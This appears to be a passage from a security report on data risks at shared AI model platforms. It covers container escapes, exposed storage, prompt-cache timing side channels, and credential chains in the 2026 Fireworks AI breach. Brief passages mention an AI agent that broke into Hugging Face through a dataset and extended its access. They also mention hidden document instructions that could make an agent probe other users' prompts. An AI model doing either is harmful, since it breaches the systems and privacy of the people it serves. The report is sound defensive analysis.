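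In the talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe using this flaw, CVE-2024-0132, at two companies. At Replicate, they found the password for the central queue on the host machine, which again gave them access to customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, another service that runs AI models, the host held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. An attacker could have used those credentials to reach customers' models, source code and secrets. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and the researchers worked with both platforms on repairs.

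Wiz found another flaw in the same toolkit in 2025, CVE-2025-23266. According to Wiz, a three-line container description was enough to take full control of the host machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, but the fix protects only platforms that have installed it.

A company can also bring the attacker's code into its own account. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* examines Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. If a company deployed a poisoned model from a public library there, an attacker could have stolen its other models and adapters. Stronger isolation between customers doesn't help, because the harmful code runs inside the victim's own account. The insurer takes the same risk if it picks a base model from a publisher it doesn't know.

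Wiz sells cloud security and publishes its successes, so its record can't be used to estimate what share of platforms would pass such a test. The flaws are well established, since the affected companies acknowledged or repaired them.

### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated hardware

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise platforms not to use containers as their only barrier. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel, or in privileged software such as Nvidia's toolkit, can therefore expose the whole machine. Containers are popular because they typically start within seconds and need little extra memory, so a platform can fit many customers' jobs on one machine.

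A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel. If each customer has a separate one, an attacker who breaks out of a container controls only that customer's virtual machine. To go further, the attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, which usually has fewer points of attack than a kernel. Virtual machines start more slowly than containers and use more memory, because each runs its own operating system. They also make GPUs harder to share, because each virtual machine usually holds a whole GPU or a fixed slice of one, even when idle.

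The two researchers also recommend safer container software such as gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. The substitute handles most requests from programs in the container, so a hostile program has fewer ways to attack the real kernel. gVisor slows programs that constantly open files or use the network, but it has little effect on the speed of long GPU calculations. GPU commands still have to reach Nvidia's driver on the host, so a flaw in that driver remains dangerous.

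With dedicated hardware, no other customer's program runs on the machine. The cloud company that owns it may still be able to read its memory, a problem that confidential computing addresses. Dedicated machines are expensive because the customer also pays for idle time. If a GPU costs p per hour and is busy for a fraction u of the time, each useful hour costs

p / u.

If the insurer's letters keep a GPU busy for six hours a day, u is 0.25, and each useful hour costs four times the rental price. On a shared service, other customers would use and pay for the remaining eighteen hours.

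A more expensive barrier helps only if it blocks the route the attacker uses. The table shows whether virtual machines and dedicated GPUs would have helped in four of the break-ins.

| Break-in | A virtual machine for each customer | A dedicated GPU machine for each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 (model file) | Helps only if the virtual machine's own identity has few rights | Helps only if the machine's identity has few rights |
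| Replicate, 2024 (shared network) | Helps only if the trusted neighbour runs outside it | Helps only if the trusted neighbour runs elsewhere |
| Nvidia toolkit, 2024 | Confines the attacker, unless the virtual machine holds credentials for the cluster | Keeps other customers' files off the machine, but cluster credentials on it still open other machines |
| Hugging Face, 2026 (dataset) | Limits the takeover of machines, but the worker's secrets remain readable | No help, because the agent entered through a dataset worker |

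The machines that Wiz broke into at Hugging Face and Replicate ran in Amazon's and Google's clouds and were probably virtual machines. This didn't protect customers from one another, because many of them shared each machine or the services behind it.

Similarly, the insurer's reserved GPUs at Fireworks separate its adapter from other customers' models, but its account and stored secrets still depend on the control plane that all customers share. Giving each job short-lived credentials with only the access it needs would reduce that risk without reserving more GPUs, although the platform's engineers would have to build and maintain the system that issues them.

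## Open storage and leaks through shared caches

Customer data can also leak from a shared AI platform without a break-in. The operator may leave its storage open to anyone who finds the address. Even when the storage is closed, one customer can sometimes work out what another has sent, because the platform answers faster when it can reuse work from an earlier request.

### Storage that anyone could open

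302.ai is a relay, a service that passes its customers' requests on to models from several AI companies. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could open a 302.ai storage container in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), it contained 17.6 million files totalling 22.7 terabytes. Nearly all of this was images, video and audio, but the container also held more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and timestamps. Some of the logs included home addresses and dates of birth. Cybernews also found logs from a sex-doll maker's customer-support chatbot.

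The files went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. Cybernews researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental but couldn't be certain how it happened, and it is unclear how long the files were public. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied anything. This is weak reassurance, because normally only the owner of a storage account can see who has read its files, and often only if the owner turned on logging beforehand.

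DeepSeek made a similar mistake in January 2025, just as its chatbot reached the top of Apple's App Store. Wiz found a database that accepted commands without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, people's conversations with the chatbot. The entries went back about three weeks. DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of Wiz's warning, but Wiz's technology chief thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find.

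An exposure at Microsoft lasted almost three years. In July 2020, its AI researchers published a signed link on GitHub for downloading some image-recognition models. The link was like the one the insurer uses to upload a large file, but it gave access to the whole storage account and let visitors change and delete files as well as read them. The account contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Some of the models were pickle files, so a visitor could also have hidden code in them for other people to download.

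Wiz found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days after hearing about it. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data. Nobody is known to have misused it, but Wiz warned that such links are hard to monitor because Azure has no central list of them.

Small companies that build apps on other companies' models have exposed even more conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher called Harry had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI. The app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Google Firebase, a ready-made storage service for apps, so almost anyone could register as an authorised user. Harry copied a sample of a million messages to analyse. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* adds that he tested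 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103 of them. Codeway fixed its apps within hours of his report in January 2026.

In 2025 researchers found an open log database at Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that search engines had indexed the database months earlier. The logs included access tokens, which an attacker could have used to take over accounts.

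Customers can't check a provider's access logs, but they can submit fake secrets and watch for anyone using them. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and fake credentials that alerted Dragos if anyone tried them (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Strangers opened the addresses and used the credentials for Amazon's cloud. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) concludes that three providers had suffered breaches and that some services had ignored zero-data-retention settings.

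The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, names the Chinese developer MiniMax as one company whose cloud systems exposed prompts, including those from customers who had opted out of storage. Dragos' bait test can prove that someone read a prompt, but a lack of response proves little, since a thief may copy a prompt without trying the bait.

### Would companies be safer running models themselves?

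A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines depends on its own storage settings rather than a platform's. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* summarises a 2024 survey in which the security company Legit Security found hundreds of open model servers and vector databases. A vector database stores documents in a numerical form that lets a model look up relevant passages, so it often contains a company's internal files. The survey found emails, financial records and API keys. Most of the owners have since secured their systems.

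Later surveys counted open servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so a server is usually open because someone changed a setting. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos research team used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and found more than 1,100 open Ollama servers. About a fifth had models ready to answer requests from strangers.

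In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported a far higher figure of about 175,000 servers in 130 countries. They had scanned the internet repeatedly over 293 days, so their total includes servers that were open only briefly. Many were on home internet connections and probably belonged to hobbyists. Nearly half could call other software as well as produce text, so a stranger might be able to do more than use up their computing time.

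Decoy servers show that strangers look for such machines. The security company Security Arsenal describes a decoy that scanners soon found and that directories of "free" models then listed under the names of more desirable ones. A developer's coding agent connected to the decoy and sent it the agent's conversation history and lists of files and of the tools the agent could run on the developer's computer. Sekoia, another security company, set up a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents. An attacker stole credentials from it and tried to misuse its agent. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar attacks on real systems that companies had left reachable from the internet, including attacks that mined cryptocurrency.

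These surveys show that running a model in-house does not by itself make it safe. They can't show that it is more dangerous than using a shared platform, because a scan counts only the open servers, and nobody knows how many companies keep theirs closed. If the insurer left its own server open, it would expose only its own letters, whereas one wrong setting at 302.ai exposed many customers. But a platform can employ specialists to check its settings, and the insurer may have nobody who knows what to check.

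### How a prompt cache reveals a request

A prompt cache stores a model's intermediate results for reuse. The results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same results for that opening. When the server can load those results from an earlier request, it computes only the rest of the prompt and sends the first token of its answer sooner.

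An attacker can use the time saved to test a guess about how another customer's prompt may have begun. The attacker sends the guessed opening and measures the wait for the first token of the reply, then does the same with random text of equal length, which can't be in the cache. If the guess gets a clearly faster answer, someone has probably sent that opening recently. The match has to start at the first token of the prompt. The insurer's program puts the same instructions before every claims letter, so an attacker who doesn't know those instructions can't test guesses about the letters.

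Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this method to test 17 providers in September and October 2024. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. An attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers timed 250 of these attacker prompts and 250 entirely new ones, and compared the results. They inferred caching only if the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was below one in a hundred million. If they found caching within a single account, they tested for it between separate accounts in the same organisation, where possible, and then between unrelated customers.

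They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's model shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. A single measurement could still mislead an attacker, because the scores for telling cached from uncached prompts were mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

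Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The timings had also shown that this model reused work on prompts with different endings, which is possible only with one of the common model designs. OpenAI had never said which design it used.

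### Why it is hard to recover a whole prompt

To read an unknown prompt, an attacker has to extend a correct guess one token at a time and detect when the match grows. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. They also couldn't just repeat a measurement, because each test puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, and the next test may match that guess instead of the victim's prompt.

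Later measurements at Fireworks show how small the signal is. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, sent prompts that shared 3,891 tokens with an earlier one from the same account. The average wait fell from 0.445 to 0.403 seconds, so each shared token saved roughly

0.042 s / 3,891 ≈ 0.000011 s,

or 11 millionths of a second. Ordinary delays on the internet vary by far more than that.

Laboratory attacks have recovered prompts under conditions that favour the attacker. One attack, cited in Abu Bakar's *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026), reproduced 62% of inputs exactly in a medical setting. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces such attacks to caches that look up stored work by the text alone, without checking which customer it came from. Abu Bakar measured how well the timing signal holds up on a server with real users. With little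 extra traffic, a cached prompt looked faster than an uncached one 65% of the time. With more traffic, this fell to as little as 53%, where chance would give 50%. Platforms cannot rely on heavy traffic as a defence, because most of these tests used one small model on one machine and an attacker could wait for a quiet hour.

### Customers who share a relay's account

Providers now limit cache sharing to a single account, but a relay may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. Fahey tested this in late 2025 with OpenRouter, a large relay. When two accounts used OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly, neither could detect the other's prompts. When they went through OpenRouter in its default mode, they shared a cache at all three providers. Every test prompt at Groq produced a cache hit on the other account's work, compared with only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when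 each customer gave OpenRouter its own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation.

The problem remained in the summer of 2026. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covered the 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's rankings during one week. For 12 of them, one account could detect another's prompts on at least one route. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic to the 28. Eleven tests were inconclusive, and four models were not tested.

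Sun and colleagues mostly didn't need to measure time. Many providers report in each answer how many tokens came from the cache, so that customers can check their discount. Unlike a timing, this number has no noise. On one route it was exact to a single token, and the researchers used it to recover a secret they had planted in a second account of their own. The secret was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four, so there were

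4⁸ = 65,536

possibilities. They got all eight words right, using 258 requests including the controls. Other routes reported cached tokens only in blocks of 128, which hides most single-token matches.

A relay can't easily give each customer a separate account. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, and OpenAI separates caches only by organisation. A relay could instead add a secret label for each customer after the public part of the prompt. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of the prompts by only 1.7 to 2.5%, because customers could still share cached work on the public instructions.

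The insurer would create the same problem on its reserved GPUs if it let outside brokers send prompts to its model without labelling each broker's requests. One broker could then test guesses about another broker's clients.

### Data left in graphics memory

Customers who share a GPU may be able to read data that earlier programs left in it. In January 2024 researchers at the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU has a small, fast memory for the data it is currently working on, and the affected chips didn't clear it between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left.

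On one AMD graphics card, the researchers collected about 181 MB of data while a model with 7 billion parameters generated a single answer. They picked out the inputs to the model's last layer and applied that layer's weights, which were public, to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy. The manufacturers issued fixes for at least some devices.

The attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't do this, so the danger is greatest where a platform lets several customers run their own code on the same GPU. The researchers didn't find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs, which most AI platforms use.

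### Comparison with a stolen key

Open storage can be worse than a stolen key. A key normally opens one customer's account, but the 302.ai container held many customers' files and the DeepSeek logs contained more keys. An intruder also needs no stolen credentials to get in, and the operator may see no unusual login.

A cache reveals far less than the insurer's API key, which would let a thief download the insurer's whole adapter with a few commands. Sun and colleagues calculate that recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests with their method, or about 12,300 per word. At that rate, a 300-word claims letter would take about 3.7 million. A thief could skip half of these, which are a control run, but would still have to send about 21 requests a second for 24 hours, the longest that OpenAI keeps cached material, and would need a route that reports every single token.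 Good guesses about the next word would reduce the number of requests.

Cache tests are more useful for checking text the attacker already has. A competitor with a leaked copy of the insurer's instructions could check whether they are still in use, but a match would show only that some customer sharing the cache had sent them.

A stolen key also makes cache attacks easier, because it puts the thief inside the account where requests share a cache. Sun and Xiao (2026) argue in *Isonomy* that permission to send requests shouldn't let someone learn anything about other requests in the same account. They warn that hidden instructions in a document could make a company's AI agent test guesses about its colleagues' prompts. Their system keeps one cache for everyone but delays each answer that reused another request's work until it would have been ready without the cache. On a scale where 0 is guessing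 and 1 is certainty, an attacker's ability to detect such reuse fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The servers still handled about 98% as many requests as with unrestricted sharing, because the delay makes customers wait but doesn't make the GPUs repeat the work.

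## How one breach reaches many customers

A shared AI platform holds keys to its customers' systems, and those systems often hold keys to others. Someone who steals one key can reach everything it opens, then use any keys found there to reach more. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice, and by mid-November three of its customers, Cursor, Uber and Notion, had told their own users about stolen data.

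### How far a stolen key reaches

A thief who reads the grader key the insurer stored on Fireworks gets into the insurer's account at the company that runs the grading model. If the insurer's programmers have also uploaded a file there containing the password to a claims database, the thief can try the database next.

Let O(k) stand for the set of systems that key k opens. The thief starts with

R₀ = O(k),

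reads the secrets stored in those systems, and adds whatever they open:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {systems opened by secrets readable in Rₙ}.

The reach of the first key is the set collected by the time another round adds nothing new. No company can fully work out the reach of its own keys, because each knows at best which secrets it stores itself.

A rough estimate takes two numbers. Suppose the platform's secrets open H customer systems, and each system leads on average to b further ones. The expected total, counting the platform itself, is

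1 + H + Hb + Hb² + … = 1 + H / (1 − b),

provided b is below 1. With H = 100 and b = 0.5, the thief reaches 201 systems. With b = 0.9, it is 1,001. Halving H roughly halves the total, while bringing b down from 0.9 to 0.5 removes four fifths of it. Real systems are much less even than this, since many lead nowhere and a few lead to thousands of computers.

### The two break-ins at Fireworks AI

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, which David relays, the intruder had used them to read environment variables in some customers' evaluation jobs. Each evaluator receives all of a customer's stored secrets as environment variables, so an intruder who could read one job's variables may have obtained every key the customer had stored for such jobs.

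In its first bulletin, dated 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. In an update on 9 November, it reported that investigators from Unit 42 had found that the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The October statement may well have been true when Fireworks made it, three days into the investigation. But customers who took it as the final result had no obvious reason to replace keys or warn people during the month before the update.

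The billing information included addresses, invoices, balances and usage records, according to 杨. Fireworks doesn't store card numbers. The intruder also saw the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources on the platform. These details are of little use by themselves, but a thief can use them to choose which of many thousands of datasets to open first.

The second break-in began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran a job that, in Fireworks' words as quoted by Greig, "led to additional customer data impact". Claims Journal reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Companies generally try to keep customer data away from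 development machines, but these machines either held such data or had something on them that could fetch it.

Fireworks was the customer in this second case, and the break-in reached its own customers through a supplier they had not chosen.

杨 writes that Fireworks detected the second break-in on the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and stopped the intruder from creating new ones, since replacing the old ones alone would have achieved little. Before the breach, the company had promised in its security documentation to follow "the principle of least privilege", meaning that each person or program gets only the access it needs. It also withdrew excessive permissions after the breach, so it had evidently not followed this principle everywhere.

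The breach also affected customers whose data the intruder never touched. Fireworks temporarily disabled dataset uploads and downloads for batch jobs and training, and moved some training jobs to an environment with additional network and storage protection.

### Cursor's agent traces

The longest known chain runs through Cursor, the maker of the code editor. It starts with a key that Cursor had given Fireworks for access to a store of agent traces. Each arrow below represents something the attacker stole or planted to reach the next system.

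```
Fireworks AI
   ↓  access key that Cursor had issued
Cursor's store of agent traces
   ↓  credentials left in the traces
Cursor's internal tools
   ↓  a credential found in internal data
Cursor's cache of editor extensions
   ↓  malicious extension
Computers of at most 5,000 users
```

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the key gave read-only access, which allowed the attacker to copy the traces but not change them. Most of the traces dated from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which keeps their work out of training. Cursor tries to remove credentials from traces but had missed some, and fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials in the copied data.

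With those few credentials, the attacker got into several of the online tools that Cursor's staff use. Presumably some of the credentials came from Cursor's own employees, who would have used the agent like everyone else. The credentials still worked in the autumn of 2026, although most of the traces were from the year before. A secret in an old log remains dangerous until somebody replaces it, and people have little reason to do that if they don't know it was logged.

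The internal tools held archived source code, some customer support emails, contact details, and summaries of agent conversations. They also held credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team, so the breach could also expose services that had no connection with either Cursor or Fireworks. A developer who emailed a key to support could not have known that its safety would later depend on another company's AI platform. Cursor sent the administrators of affected teams a list of keys to replace and asked the issuing services to cancel them.

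On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the cache from which Cursor's editor downloads extensions. The altered copies never appeared in the public marketplace from which Cursor takes its extensions, so checking there would not have revealed them. They were available for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day, and Cursor says only that they may have received a malicious copy. It warned them that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

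Cursor's account describes its discovery of the intruder and the cancellation of the Fireworks key before the malicious extension. If the events happened in that order, the attacker was still using one stolen credential while Cursor was cancelling others. Cancelling the first key does not disable the keys the attacker obtained through it, so the defender has to trace the whole chain of keys faster than the attacker does.

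The attacker did not reach Cursor's own product. Cursor ships its editor from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never entered, and its release-signing keys stayed safe. If the attacker had been able to alter an official update, far more than 5,000 computers could have been affected. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt it blocked on 1 November. By then Cursor had shut down some services as a precaution, and it later replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure.

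### Uber's driver's licences

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use in its work. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026) reports that intruders entered it with credentials stolen from Fireworks. They took names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers from images of driver's licences. Uber's security systems raised no alarm because the credentials were valid.

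The missing alarm is more striking because Uber's own cloud security team, rather than its supplier, managed the environment under Uber's usual procedures, according to the Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*. But a provider that processes images is expected to open many of them, and a thief using its credentials does the same. An alarm therefore has to rely on something other than the login, such as where the request comes from or how much it copies. Cursor has since tightened network restrictions so that, where its suppliers allow it, stolen credentials won't work from unexpected locations.

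A delay in warning Uber may also have helped the theft succeed. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October and began to contain it. The intruders read Uber's data on 7 October, according to an official filing cited in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). Uber heard from Fireworks on 9 October and cut the connection. Even after a platform locks an intruder out of its own systems, a copied key can keep working on a customer's systems until the customer knows to disable it.

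Reports differ on what the credentials opened. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story, says the intruders got into "Uber's account with the provider". CyberSec24, relaying a report by the news site The Record, says they entered storage that belonged to Uber. Both could be true if the intruders found the key to the storage inside Uber's account at Fireworks. In the first version, Fireworks failed to protect one customer's account, while in the second, Uber's data was outside Fireworks' systems, which held only the key.

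The known number of victims grew as Uber's filings came out. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, counted only 7,870 people, from notices in three states. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*, gives a later figure of 149,346 people in the United States, from a filing in Texas. Uber had not identified any misuse of the data when it wrote to the victims.

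Uber says the stolen credentials opened none of its other systems. Licence images don't contain passwords either, so the breach spread no further, but the drivers still face its consequences. Cursor could replace its credentials within days. A driver may be able to get a new licence number, but can't change their date of birth or easily move house.

Stan points out that nobody has explained why an AI provider had access to driver's licences. It may have been for reading text from images, a common use of AI models. That would not explain whether Fireworks needed access to so many licences at once, or after the work was done.

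### Notion's chat transcripts

Intruders took chat transcripts that Notion had placed in Fireworks' systems. Fireworks sorted these transcripts into categories for Insights, Notion's feature for tracking AI use. The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. The transcripts contained what people and the AI had written to each other, but not the results of tool calls, which are the documents and other material that the AI fetches while it works.

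According to Notion (2026), Fireworks told the company on the evening of 2 November that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks wrote that customer data might be involved after all. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, 15 days after the second break-in, and Notion could then see what the intruders had reached. Deleting the data promptly protected it against further theft but couldn't recover any copies already taken.

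These transcripts also show how narrow a promise of zero data retention can be. Fireworks says that its inference service, where that promise applies by default, was unaffected. Notion also used that service, to run open-weight models inside its product, but it lost a dataset of earlier conversations, which had to be stored. A sentence typed into Notion's AI could therefore pass through Fireworks without being retained and later return there as part of a stored file.

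Nobody has reported a further step in this chain, though a password in one of the chats could open one.

| Customer | What Fireworks held | What the intruders reached next | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A key to a store of agent traces | Internal tools, then the extension cache | Traces from fewer than 0.05% of users; at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious extension |
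| Uber | Credentials for a store of driver's licence images | No other Uber systems, according to Uber | 149,346 people in the United States |
| Notion | Chat transcripts for the Insights feature | Nothing reported, though some chats may contain passwords | Users in fewer than 1% of workspaces |

### One intrusion or several

As David notes, Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first got the company's internal credentials, so customers who stayed can't judge whether the repairs closed the original way in. The second break-in came by a different route, 18 days after Fireworks found the first. It may have been a coincidence that a supplier was compromised just then, or the intruder may have learned during the first break-in where the development machines were.

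David also finds that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind the losses at Cursor, Uber and Notion. All three companies point to Fireworks, and all three incidents came after the misuse of its credentials. The access to Uber's data on 7 October fits the first break-in. Notion first heard in November, which would fit the second, but investigators were still finding new losses from the first then. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed its key but does not link this to the date of either break-in.

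It is also unclear who did it. Fireworks blames a financially motivated LLMjacking group, but Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this is the company's own claim, which outsiders can't check. Bloomberg reports that the evidence links the group to the early October break-in, and that Fireworks gave no information on who was behind the later one. Yet the company's bulletin, as Greig quotes it, attributes the later break-in to "the unauthorized third party", which sounds like the same intruder.

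Even knowing who breached Fireworks might not settle who attacked its customers, because some groups obtain access and sell it to others. A stolen key can be copied any number of times, so one theft at Fireworks could have supplied several attackers with different aims. People who only wanted cheap computing time would have no obvious reason to open licence images or plant a malicious extension. But a developer's computer is a good place to collect more keys, and a group that trades in keys would have a use for 5,000 of them.

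### Shared machines or stored keys

The known facts don't support blaming shared hardware, even though it is what distinguishes a shared platform from a company's own servers. Nobody has reported that one customer's program broke out of its container at Fireworks or read another's data from a GPU. Fireworks found no effect on its inference service, where different customers' requests most clearly run side by side, or on its Training SDK, which customers use to run their own training procedures. By most accounts, Uber's licence images and Cursor's traces were not on Fireworks' machines. The intruders could have taken the same things even if all three companies had paid for dedicated GPUs.

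Stored keys explain the length of the chains but only partly explain why one break-in produced so many of them. The intruder also had to get from a single set of credentials to several customers' accounts, which was possible because Fireworks manages all accounts through common systems and its internal credentials worked across some of them. In the estimate above, shared administration makes H large, and secrets left in traces, emails and job settings raise b. If every customer had a separate installation with its own administrators' credentials, H would be close to 1 for each theft. However, separate installations would cost more to run, and few customers of a cheap service would pay for them.

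Isolation failures can also expose keys that give an attacker wider access. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July started with a badly checked dataset and got its first secret from a shared machine. Careless permissions then let it extend its access, which grew most when it found a credential that several systems shared. Weak isolation and poorly restricted keys can therefore both contribute to a breach, but at Fireworks there is evidence only for the explanation about keys.

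The breach also affected far fewer customers than it could have. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and says a "limited number" of accounts were affected. The stolen credentials may have opened only some accounts, or Fireworks may have stopped the intruder before they got into more. An intruder looking for keys to sell might also have ignored most of what was there.

This affects the insurer's choice between leaving its letters with Fireworks and keeping them in its own cloud storage for Fireworks to read. The second option, which resembles what Uber and Cursor did, avoids putting a copy on someone else's servers, but it creates a key that a thief could use to read the letters in the insurer's storage. Its main advantage is that after a breach, the insurer could shut off access itself, as Uber and Cursor could, and check its own storage logs. Notion had to wait for Fireworks to tell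 it which conversations had been taken.

### Braintrust, LiteLLM and Mercor

A smaller breach in May 2026 illustrates mainly the first step in such a chain. Braintrust runs a platform on which companies test and monitor their AI systems, and it stores their keys to AI providers for this purpose. Intruders got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. Braintrust discovered this on 4 May, after a report of suspicious behaviour, and wrote to its customers the next day. SecurityWeek reports that the intruders had probably gained access to the stored keys through the account.

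Braintrust confirmed that one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their AI use. It advised all customers to replace the keys they used with it. Customers with no sign of damage also needed to do this, because a stolen key looks the same as a safe one until somebody uses it. Five months later, Fireworks' evaluation jobs needed the same kind of stored key for the same purpose.

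LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies install to route their AI requests. Its developers checked their code with a popular open-source vulnerability scanner. Autodesk explains that in March 2026, attackers exploited a weakness in the scanner's GitHub Actions pipeline, the automated system that builds and tests its code. This gave them LiteLLM's publishing tokens for PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Anyone with these tokens could release code to everyone who installs LiteLLM, and the attackers used them to publish malicious versions.

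The gateway was a valuable target because it holds the keys to all the AI providers a company uses. The stolen collection contained development secrets and credentials from many organisations. Security researchers found it on the dark web in August, five months after the attack. Autodesk, which makes design software, was mentioned in the collection, but it investigated and found no sign that anyone had accessed its systems or data. A company named in stolen data has reason to check its keys, even though the mention alone doesn't prove that its own systems were breached.

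Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, was reportedly one of the companies breached through LiteLLM that spring. Such a supplier may work for several competing developers, and its files can show what each is trying to teach its models. A developer's material could be exposed even if only the supplier had installed the malicious software. How much was at risk depends on what the secrets stolen from Mercor gave access to, and that can't be determined for any particular developer from the route of the attack alone.

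The possible victims at Fireworks were companies with an account, so Fireworks could write to each one. Anyone can install LiteLLM without registering, so its developers can't warn users they don't know about. Fireworks could also cancel its internal credentials centrally, whereas each company that had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM had to find it, remove it and replace any secrets it might have read.

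The break-in at Cursor combined both routes. It began with a key that one company had given to another and ended, on 29 October, with users downloading malicious software from a source they trusted. Attackers could use any secrets on those users' computers for further break-ins, and most of the people eventually affected would never have heard of Fireworks.

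## How file size and bandwidth limit the theft of weights

A thief who has broken into a server still has to get the data out, usually over a network. Sending the weights of a large model can take minutes or days, while a stolen key takes no noticeable time. Defenders can lengthen the transfer by limiting how fast data can leave.

### Transfer times

Operators measure files in bytes and connections in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits, so

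transfer time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second.

For the 70-billion-parameter model at 140 GB, a connection of 1 Gbit/s gives

8 × 140,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. At 10 Mbit/s, a hundredth of that speed, the same file takes about 31 hours.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint of the model | 700 GB | 93 minutes | 6.5 days |
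| The model's weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| An adapter for the model | 0.55 GB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Personal details of 150,000 people, as text (200 bytes each) | 30 MB | 0.2 seconds | 24 seconds |
| An API key | 100 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. An intruder who uses only a tenth of it, to attract less attention, needs ten times as long. The delay helps only if somebody reacts in time. The agent got into Hugging Face on a Saturday and the company cut it off on the Monday, so at a weekend even a 31-hour transfer may finish before anyone stops it.

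### Limits on outgoing traffic

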